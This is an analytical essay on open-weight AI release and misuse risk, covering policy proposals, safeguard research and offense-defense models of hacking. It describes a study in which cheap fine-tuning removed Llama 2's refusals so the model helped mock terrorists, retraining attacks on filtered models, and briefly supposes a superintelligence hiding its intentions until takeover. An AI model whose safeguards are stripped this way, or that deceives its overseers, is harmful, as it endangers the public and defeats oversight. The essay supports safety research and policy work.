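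*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), an economics paper, gives two rules that help describe the problem. On a hypothetical low-lying island, each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. If the weakest dike breaks, the whole island floods, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution. The paper calls this the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, protection equals the largest contribution. For example, if several batteries around a city fire at a single incoming missile, only one of them needs to hit it.

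Restraint among the holders of a catastrophic weapon follows the weakest-link rule. If one of a million holders starts a pandemic, the restraint of the other 999,999 doesn't protect anyone. Developing a defense can be closer to the best-shot rule, because one laboratory that designs a good vaccine can share it with the world. Open release therefore gives more laboratories a chance to find a vaccine, but also gives the least restrained person in the world a chance to start a pandemic.

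*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. Everyone in such an experiment benefits from the protection, just as an islander who neglects a dike floods their own house. The weakest-link result is therefore encouraging only about people who share that interest in restraint. It doesn't carry over to somebody who wants the flood or doesn't realize that their dike is weak. The best-shot result is discouraging too, because even if everyone has the tools to develop a vaccine, each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it.

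### Esvelt's argument about model weights

Esvelt applied this reasoning to open-weight models in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), a paper from MIT and the biosecurity organization SecureBio on which he was senior author. The paper starts from the optimistic assumption that developers will one day build models that reliably refuse to help with biological weapons, and examines whether such a model would still be safe if its developer published the weights.

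To find out, they recruited 17 people with varying knowledge of biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists and said openly that they wanted to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. This openness simulated the perfect safeguards of a future model, because even the models of 2023 usually refused such blatant requests. Each participant questioned both the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model, and a "Spicy" version that outside developers had fine-tuned to answer anything. The researchers chose the 1918 virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, which gives it about a 95 percent chance of failing to spread.

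The ordinary version almost always refused, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. In one to three hours, no participant gathered all the information needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. Removing the model's safeguards had cost about $200, compared with the estimated $5 million in computing power that Meta had spent to train the original.

The experiment is weak evidence about how much AI helps a terrorist. It was small, only 11 of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely, and no group used only a search engine. Having a written plan is also far from having the virus. Gopal and colleagues reply that they claimed only that a model acting as a patient tutor makes the information easier to find and use, not that the information was unavailable elsewhere. Their evidence about safeguards is much stronger. If removing a model's refusals costs $200,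 training it to refuse more reliably does little to make an open release safe.

Models have become much more capable since then. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) reports that models can now outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Scientists have also recently used AI to produce novel viruses (Guerra, 2026, *Newly created viruses are a warning*).

Gopal and colleagues say they support transparent research, make open-source software, and deeply regret their findings. They compare powerful models to nuclear reactors, which societies do not open to everyone even though wider experimentation could plausibly improve them. In their view, a technology can become so destructive that the benefits of sharing it no longer justify the predictable misuse. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that point but that future models would.

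They propose liability rather than a ban. A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights, or fails to prevent their theft, would have to pay for any catastrophe the model helps cause, whoever carries out the attack. The law would apply only above a set number of deaths or amount of damage. Developers would also have to buy insurance priced according to how dangerous the model is, so releasing a model with no feasible route to catastrophe would cost nothing extra.

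This proposal leaves harmless open models alone and doesn't require an official to decide which ones are harmless. However, the damage from a severe pandemic would exceed what any developer or insurer could pay. The paper allows for a cap on liability, like the one in American law for nuclear power plants, but the public would bear the losses above the cap. Investigators might also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, or the developer might be in a country that doesn't impose this liability.

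### Keeping AI from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes preventing the spread of dangerous AI a task for national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. The paper treats rival states and terrorists as different problems. A state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI has much to lose, so its rivals can deter it by threatening to sabotage the project. Terrorists may not care about threats. The paper argues that since governments can't reliably change what terrorists want, they should limit what terrorists can do.

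Under the strategy, governments would track advanced AI chips to keep smugglers from diverting them. Developers would protect their weights from theft and build safeguards into the models they offer to customers. The strategy treats published weights as impossible to recall, and it draws a red line at open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. Many other open models would be unaffected.

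The red line is necessary because controlling chips does little to reduce this danger. Running thousands of AI hackers at once takes a great deal of computing power, but a single rented machine might be enough to get advice on a failed laboratory procedure. Once the weights of a model that can give such advice are public, terrorists could get it even if they were denied large numbers of chips.

The history of nuclear weapons gives the strategy some support. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the small number of nuclear states, and no terrorist group is known to have acquired a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported those efforts while they were enemies, so rivals can cooperate to keep a weapon from everyone else. The precedent is weaker for AI because anyone can copy a file of weights, whereas bomb material is scarce and hard to produce.

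Bostrom suggested having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. A closed AI model is a similar arrangement, because the public can use the model but only the developer has the weights. But Bostrom also considered keeping dangerous knowledge secret a stopgap at best, because somebody else will eventually rediscover it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect nonproliferation only to provide a delay. That delay is valuable if somebody uses it to build defenses, but it doesn't settle what to do if no adequate defense is possible.

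### Enforcement also concentrates power

Bostrom's answer for a world that stays vulnerable is preventive policing that can stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction, together with global governance strong enough to make every state take part. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI software interprets the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behavior, and they can send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

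Anyone who supports open release out of fear of concentrated power will find this remedy worse than the problem. Bostrom lists many of the dangers himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government controlled by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a system built for emergencies and left switched off would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it so that several independent parties must approve each use, but leaves open how likely this is to work. He also declines to judge whether the protection would be worth the danger. He writes that a solution one dominant superpower imposed on everyone else would theoretically be satisfactory as far as his hypothesis is concerned.

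The formula can also show the weakness of trusting a few holders. A very low p is plausible for mass murder because hardly anyone wants it, but plenty of ordinary, ambitious people want power. If, for illustration, each of ten holders had a 1 percent chance per year of permanently seizing control of a country, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10 percent a year. Keeping the number of holders small therefore protects well against an attack that appeals to one person in a million, but poorly against one that appeals to many leaders. Bostrom makes the same distinction about nuclear first strikes, which worry him more when the incentives would tempt a normal government.

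Still, withholding a model's weights is a much milder measure than the Panopticon. It restricts a few developers, while everyone else can still use the model through a monitored service. Supporters of withholding can also argue that releasing a sufficiently dangerous model could lead to the police state that advocates of openness fear. If millions of people already have the means to cause a catastrophe, watching all of them may be the only protection left. Bostrom expects that after an attack had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

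This reply works only if withholding keeps the capability from spreading. Restraint among developers is also a weakest-link problem, because a single company can defeat it by publishing a comparable model. The public would then have given up some independence from the leading companies without becoming safer. To prevent that, the rules would have to cover every country where somebody can train such a model. The harder some countries resisted, the more enforcement would resemble the global authority that Bostrom describes.

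Hendrycks and colleagues present their strategy as a middle course between open weights for everybody and a monopoly held by one power. Several states would keep advanced AI, and each could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the rest. This gives some protection against a single world ruler, but it protects citizens much less from their own governments and largest companies, which would have capabilities nobody else in the country could match.

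Some of Bostrom's more modest proposals avoid much of this difficulty, such as tracking key laboratory materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and making biotechnology suppliers verify who their customers are. These measures restrict far fewer people than a rule for every computer owner would, and they would still make an attack harder after somebody released the weights.

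## The middle positions: conditional release, delay, and defense instead of restriction

Suppose a company has built a model that can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, and it wants to publish the weights. People who want neither a ban on open models nor release without conditions disagree about what to do. The government could require safety tests and block the release if the model fails. The company could hold the weights back for a year or two while hospitals and laboratories prepare. The government could also allow the release and focus on checking who buys synthetic DNA, or restrict such open models only after one has done some limited harm. These policies differ on when to act and who should bear the burden.

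### Release after testing

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some people accused Anthropic, which had not signed the technology companies' letter, of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a July 27 statement on its website that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

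Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and secret police, so a ban on published models wouldn't prevent this. He would instead restrict sales of advanced chips to China and crack down on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as their makers intend. He thinks open weights may well add to these dangers, but that banning businesses from using them wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

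To deal with misuse, Amodei wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and would show whether open models are more dangerous. He disputes the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defense would take years even in what he considers the best case, Operation Warp Speed, the American crash program for COVID-19 vaccines.

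Amodei doesn't say what should happen when an open model fails the tests. A closed model could still be sold with filters or restricted access, but the developer of an open one would have to remove the dangerous capability or not publish. In practice, a testing rule would then ban open models above some level of capability. Scott Alexander made much the same complaint on Astral Codex Ten, where he called Anthropic's position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A rule that closed models can pass more easily would also help companies that sell them, including Anthropic. That is a good reason to have somebody else write the tests, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

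At least one open-weight developer, Z.ai, accepts stricter treatment of open models. The framework it helped write sets earlier warning triggers for them because restricting access to a closed model reduces some of the risk. Tse and colleagues judge a model by its capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. Because this assessment includes society's defenses, a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable in five years if those defenses improve.

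In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose several tiers of access instead of a pass-or-fail decision. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without receiving the weights. They concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

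The comparison with medical data is imperfect because a scientist who leaks health records harms the people in them, while one who leaks a model's weights turns a restricted release into an open one for everybody. A single careless member can therefore defeat the whole arrangement. A sandbox avoids this risk but leaves the developer in control. Still, letting vetted institutions download the weights could help check concentrated power. If fifty universities and public agencies in several countries each held a copy, no single executive or president could easily take all of them back.

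Engineers may also find compromises between open and closed release. Stephen Casper, a researcher on AI safeguards, mentions one in a December 2025 talk (Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). A developer could publish some of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody could run the whole model without access to that server. Researchers still have to make such a split secure and efficient.

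All of these schemes need an agreed standard, and none exists. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this baseline keeps changing. They report that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

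OpenAI's comparison measures marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can mislead over a series. If each of ten successive models made an attack 10 percent easier than the last, no single release would look decisive, but together they would make the attack about 2.6 times as easy. A standard therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a task that no published model may help a beginner complete.

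### Delay and the adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could soon help terrorists do enormous damage and that somebody will try. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), she argues that a fixed limit on AI abilities gets harder to enforce every year, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Rules about the most advanced systems can focus on a few huge data centers, but rules meant to keep a particular skill rare have to cover more and more computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

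Toner would use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. This period, which she calls the adaptation buffer, starts when people know that the capability exists or is clearly coming, and ends when it is widely available. During the buffer, governments could help power companies and other essential services improve their computer security. They could also stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop treatments that work against many pathogens. Toner presents these ideas as sketches, since she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity.

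A simple calculation shows when the buffer is long enough:

exposure = time needed to deploy the defense − buffer

If the defense is ready before the buffer ends, the exposure is zero. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Threat | Time to deploy the defense | Buffer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that finds flaws in a web browser | 4 months | 6 months | none |
| AI that helps make a pandemic virus | 36 months | 6 months | 30 months |

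In the browser case, the maker uses the new AI first, repairs the flaws and sends the update to almost everyone before attackers have an equivalent model, so further delay would protect nobody. In the pandemic case, every extra month of buffer removes a month of exposure. If forecasters had warned of the danger a year earlier and governments had acted on the warning, exposure would fall from 30 months to 18. If developers also held back open models with this skill for another year, it would fall to six. Suppose each year of exposure carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The total chance would fall from about 23 percent to 15 percent with the earlier warning, and to 5 percent with both measures.

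The results depend heavily on the buffer. With a buffer of three months, roughly the lag that Raschka measured, the browser's users would be exposed for one month and the public would be exposed to the pandemic threat for 33 months. The time to deploy a defense also varies within a field, because a browser updates itself but a hospital may run old equipment that is hard to replace.

Toner proposes starting the buffer earlier, through better forecasts, and ending it later, through limited efforts to slow the spread of specific skills. She supports the usual practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. She has also found that many people who argue for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want only a year or two of delay. If so, part of the public debate is about permanent restrictions that few of them want.

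The calculation treats each threat separately and assumes that people start work on defenses at once. Toner worries that several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. The same experts and officials would have to handle all of them, so each defense would take longer. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and the buffer would end before anyone knew it had started. If no affordable defense is possible, even a long buffer would leave people exposed indefinitely.

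### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put even less trust in restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call on governments to build resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. Their proposed measures include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts, setting up early warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. They argue that all of these are worth doing however AI turns out.

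They treat open releases separately. They cautiously recommend publishing models because it promotes competition and makes AI available for defense. But they concede that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would fail because many organizations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would leave society dependent on a single line of defense, so if everyone relied on a few closed models and one leaked, no other defenses would be ready. Like the signatories of the July letter, they worry about single points of failure, and they cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as an example.

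Part of their objection is about political legitimacy. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument against licenses and bans. But a developer that publishes a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and can't opt out.

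The two returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders useful time. But they estimate that open models trail closed ones by a few months at most, so restriction can't give defenders much more time than that. Their best example of adaptation is automated tools for finding software flaws. For years these tools have searched on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders ended up relying on them, partly because defenders know their own systems better than an attacker does.

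That history offers limited reassurance. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again while defenses catch up. Society could absorb the early attacks because none killed millions of people, so the example supports adaptation where failure is damaging but survivable.

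For biology, they argue instead that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances, much as Bostrom suggested. These measures are also restrictions, but they burden laboratory suppliers and their customers instead of AI developers, and one careless supplier could undermine them. The disagreement with people like Amodei is therefore partly about where to impose restrictions.

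Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested far too little in resilience. They blame the difficulty of getting many agencies to cooperate, and doubt the competence of the American federal government in particular. This is a problem for their position, because a country could take their advice to leave models unrestricted but never build the defenses. They answer that relying on restriction makes the eventual damage worse. That is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but it doesn't show that a country with poor defenses should leave models unrestricted.

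#### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin also wants stronger defenses, but only those that don't give more power to a central authority. He calls this approach d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than technologies that help them attack. His essay *d/acc* (2025) describes a hypothetical new virus in 2042. Pocket devices detect it in the air, buildings already filter their air, and medical centers can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 percent of people follow alerts from their devices to wear masks or stay home, and the outbreak ends within two months.

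Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters prevent half of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. If masks and staying home prevent 40 percent of the rest, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. No single measure has to be perfect. Filters also work on an airborne virus whatever its genetic sequence, so an attacker can't easily evade them as Esvelt fears one could evade vaccines. But somebody has to install them in most of the world's crowded buildings before the attack.

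Buterin criticizes people who want to decentralize AI but ignore defense. He argues that where attack is easier than defense, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. He also doesn't trust central control to keep people safe. He points out that virus research funded by major governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

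People who work on AI safety raised the objection Buterin found most compelling, that defensive technology might take decades, while AI as capable as humans could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In reply, he first proposes legal liability, preferably for the people who use AI, but also for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, so that they have a reason to secure it. He would also put a kind of tax on control, so that developers who keep control of their models owe the public more than those who give it up. This would encourage developers to publish their models, whereas the liability rule that Gopal and colleagues proposed would discourage it.

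If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop unless three international bodies signed a permission every week, and the permission would cover all the chips or none. This would give people more time to prepare for capabilities that nobody had developed yet. It would help much less against a dangerous model already in circulation, because Buterin deliberately exempts consumer computers.

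### Waiting for a first limited harm

Alexander agrees that published models may do serious damage, but he doesn't want AI safety advocates to spend their influence on preventing it. In his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public resents preparing for disasters and then demands drastic action after the first one. Advocates should therefore push for early action only where acting after a disaster would be too late. He thinks an AI takeover is such a case, since a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. If criminals use open models for hacking, by contrast, they may do billions of dollars in damage, and then governments will act.

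He applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, though they frighten him more. Most would-be bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Before AI makes such people a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and he expects the government to panic and ban everything. By then, the supporters of open weights would have had a fair chance to show that defense works. He thinks they deserve that chance because open models could keep ordinary people from becoming dependent on a few corporations.

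Alexander himself gives the strongest argument against this plan. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. He replies that AI will probably make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

His reply is somewhat persuasive. Suppose that serious attempts happen independently, on average once every two years, and that AI takes one year to go from the small improvement to the large one. Then there is a 61 percent chance that no attempt happens during that year to serve as a warning. If AI quadruples the number of attempts, that chance falls to 14 percent. These figures are made up, but they show how much the plan depends on AI encouraging early, clumsy attacks. The warning also has to be visible, and investigators have to connect it with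 an open model.

Anthrax may also be a misleading example. It doesn't normally spread from person to person, so a slightly better attack kills slightly more people. But a contagious virus dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case, and can spread around the world if each causes more. A small improvement in an attacker's skill could then make the difference between no deaths and a pandemic, so the first harm anyone noticed might not be limited.

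The larger problem is that a ban can't recall the models people have already downloaded. Postponing an irreversible choice has what economists call quasi-option value, because it gives time to learn more. But the irreversible step here is publication, and Alexander would postpone only the restriction. His plan works if every model in circulation when the first attack happens is still only a little dangerous. It fails if one release skips most of the steps between a twofold and a thousandfold improvement, or if somebody finds a way to get much more out of an old model. Waiting therefore makes more sense for hacking, where societies can recover from early attacks, than for pandemics.

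### What developers can build in before release

Developers would have less need to choose between publishing and withholding a model if they could first remove its dangerous capabilities. People can usually remove trained refusals from published weights, so researchers have looked for protections that are harder to undo. The most promising is to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all.

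O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the data. For others, a program searched every document for terms on a list related to biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version used a small AI classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

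To avoid working with real weapons information, the researchers tested the models' knowledge of related but fairly harmless biology. They used a public multiple-choice test with four answers per question. Always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which a model couldn't compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

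The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is small in absolute terms, about 0.05 percent of the original training text. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They suspect finding good material would be harder than paying for the computing. Experts spent more than $200,000 making the relatively harmless dataset and tests used in the experiment, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

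Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard applied after training helped, but no combination of defenses worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers note that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because Gopal and colleagues worried that a model could act as a patient tutor, explaining documents a beginner wouldn't understand.

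Filtering training data seems to work better for specific facts than for attitudes. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic or trying to help with harmful requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that removing whole documents also wastes good data, because unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents. It studies removing individual tokens instead.

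Later research suggests that developers can make relearning even harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also, at intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. With a model of one billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone. The study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and the model was tiny by current standards.

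Developers of specialized biology models have already relied on filtering training data. The makers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody had established how well this protection would survive retraining in these kinds of models.

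#### Removable knowledge

A filtered model is also less useful to defenders, since vaccine researchers need to know about viruses. For this reason among others, Narayanan and Kapoor classify techniques that make a model "forget" as nonproliferation. A developer could train one model with the sensitive knowledge and another without it, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive.

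*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to get both. This is the work by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned as a possible way to make open models safer. The method, GRAM, adds a small group of artificial neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, training mainly changes the virology group and often leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Knowledge of virology therefore gathers in that group, which the developer can delete afterwards.

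The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights, using four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized computer code). Deleting a subject's group of weights removed the knowledge nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the model's other performance stayed close to normal. Retraining on the deleted subject restored little of the knowledge, whereas a model that had only "unlearned" it regained almost all of it. Since each of the four groups can be kept or deleted, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

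GRAM did better than filtering when the data was only partly labeled. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training text. A filter would let the unlabeled dangerous material through, but GRAM still steered much of the knowledge into the right group. This matters because nobody can correctly label everything in a frontier model's training data.

The method worked at every model size Roland and colleagues tried, up to five billion weights, and larger models lost more of the deleted ability relative to a normal model of the same size. But they note that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones, and absolute ability is what matters to an attacker. Anthropic calls the work preliminary in its summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, and says that none of its products use it. The experiments measured how well models predict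 text, not whether they can help with a practical task. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate.

Hacking is probably hard to isolate, because finding a flaw in a program and repairing it both require a good understanding of code. Virology may be easier to isolate. It is also less important for keeping the powerful in check, since a newspaper or an opposition party can do without a model that knows how to grow viruses. A developer that published a model without its virology capabilities could therefore prevent a good deal of harm and still give the public most of what it needs. If it instead removed the cybersecurity capabilities from the published version, the public would lose a tool for protecting itself against intrusion, while the developer would still have the complete model.

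## When shared access helps attackers more than defenders

When a developer publishes the weights of an AI model that finds security flaws, the people who fix software and the people who break into it get the model on the same day. The signatories of the July letter expect defenders to gain more from this, while Amodei expects attackers to. Which side gains more depends on how good the model is and on what defenders can do with its results.

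### Scaling up both sides

Scholars have often described the offense–defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1, which implies that an attacker would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go around the wall. If both sides double their budgets, the country can close the gap, and the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was a significant reason the Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border.

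In simple models of both invasions and hacking, extra spending helps the attacker when both sides spend little, because the attacker can look for gaps. When both spend a lot, the defender can close nearly all the gaps. Better AI tools have much the same effect as bigger budgets, because they let both sides find more flaws for the same effort.

One hacking model counts zero-days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds D, the attacker holds an average of A × (N − D)/N zero-days. With ten flaws, the average is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and zero when each finds all ten.

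### Ten flaws

These averages don't show how often the attacker holds at least one zero-day, and one may be enough to break in. Suppose both sides use the same AI, which finds any given flaw with probability x, and the defender immediately patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only after finding one that the defender missed, which has probability x(1−x). The probability that the attacker holds at least one of the ten is then

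1 − (1 − x(1−x))^10

The probability that an attacker holds a zero-day is about 61 percent when the share of flaws the AI finds, x, is 0.1. It is 94 percent at x = 0.5, 61 percent again at x = 0.9, and 10 percent at x = 0.99. The AI therefore has to find more than nine in ten flaws before the defender is safer than when it found one in ten. In a bigger program with a thousand flaws, an attacker would almost certainly hold a zero-day even at x = 0.99, and x would have to reach 0.9999 to bring the probability down to 10 percent.

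The formula treats the two searches as independent, which may make it too pessimistic. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the flaws found by automated tools might overlap more than those found by human searchers, which would favor the defender. If both searches always found the same flaws, the attacker would never have an unpatched one. This is an argument for giving both sides the same open model, although attackers can add methods of their own.

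Defenders who have access to a tool may also fail to use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favorable result holds only if companies actually invest in defense. If attackers find 99 percent of the flaws in a hospital's software and the defenders still find only 10 percent, the attackers are virtually certain to have a way in. If the defenders get the AI first, the percentages are reversed and the attackers' chance of having a way in is about 1 percent. A developer that publishes a new model without giving defenders early access gives up this head start.

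### Late patches

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Let p be the share of discovered flaws that defenders patch before an attacker can use them. The attacker's chance of holding any given flaw becomes x(1 − px), which gives these probabilities of holding at least one:

| Chance of finding each flaw (x) | All patched in time | 90% patched in time | 50% patched in time |
|---|---|---|---|
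| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 68% | 99.9% |

The speed of patching hardly matters when the AI finds few flaws, because there is little to patch, but it matters most when the AI finds nearly all of them. If defenders patch in time only half of the flaws they find, or fewer, every improvement in the shared AI helps the attacker, however good the AI becomes.

Better AI may itself delay patching, since more discoveries mean more fixes to write, test and install. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated a network of 260 computer systems. Once usable discoveries arrived faster than staff could handle them, unrepaired flaws piled up and break-ins spread further. In a version where AI made discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity reduced the damage more than a 60 percent weakening of the connections between systems did.

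Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model flaws as a queue that each flaw leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. When they made flaws arrive, get patched and get exploited four times faster, successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Attackers exploited the same share of flaws as before, but there were four times as many. If AI only finds old flaws sooner, the supply should eventually run down. When only attackers got the speedup, successful exploits rose to 13.23 per unit of time.

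Their real data is more worrying because, in records of 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects, a small number stayed open far longer than the typical repair time would suggest. Some of the same researchers studied why such long-lived flaws matter in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026). In their main model, attackers who are working on a flaw attract others to it. With one set of invented numbers, attackers exploited a flaw 34 times on average before defenders patched it. When the researchers doubled the capabilities of both sides, defenders' patching kept up but their discovery of flaws didn't. The average became infinite because the number of attackers grew without limit around the few flaws that defenders were slowest to find.

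That doubling wasn't quite even, because Cosandal and colleagues left the rate at which attackers finish and move on unchanged. The attackers' net growth therefore more than tripled, while the defenders' rate of discovery only doubled. The infinite average also depends on the assumption that attackers never lose interest in an old flaw. But the example shows that defenders can fall behind if they improve only one part of their work.

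Defenders also have to keep up with new flaws. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that repeated testing and repair will almost surely cover a fixed list of attacks on an AI system. The proof assumes that testers always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. For 1,000 possible attacks and a 10 percent chance of finding each one per round, their formula gives at least a 95 percent chance of covering them all within 100 rounds. If the list keeps growing, defenders can eventually stop each attack on it but always have at least one they can't yet stop.

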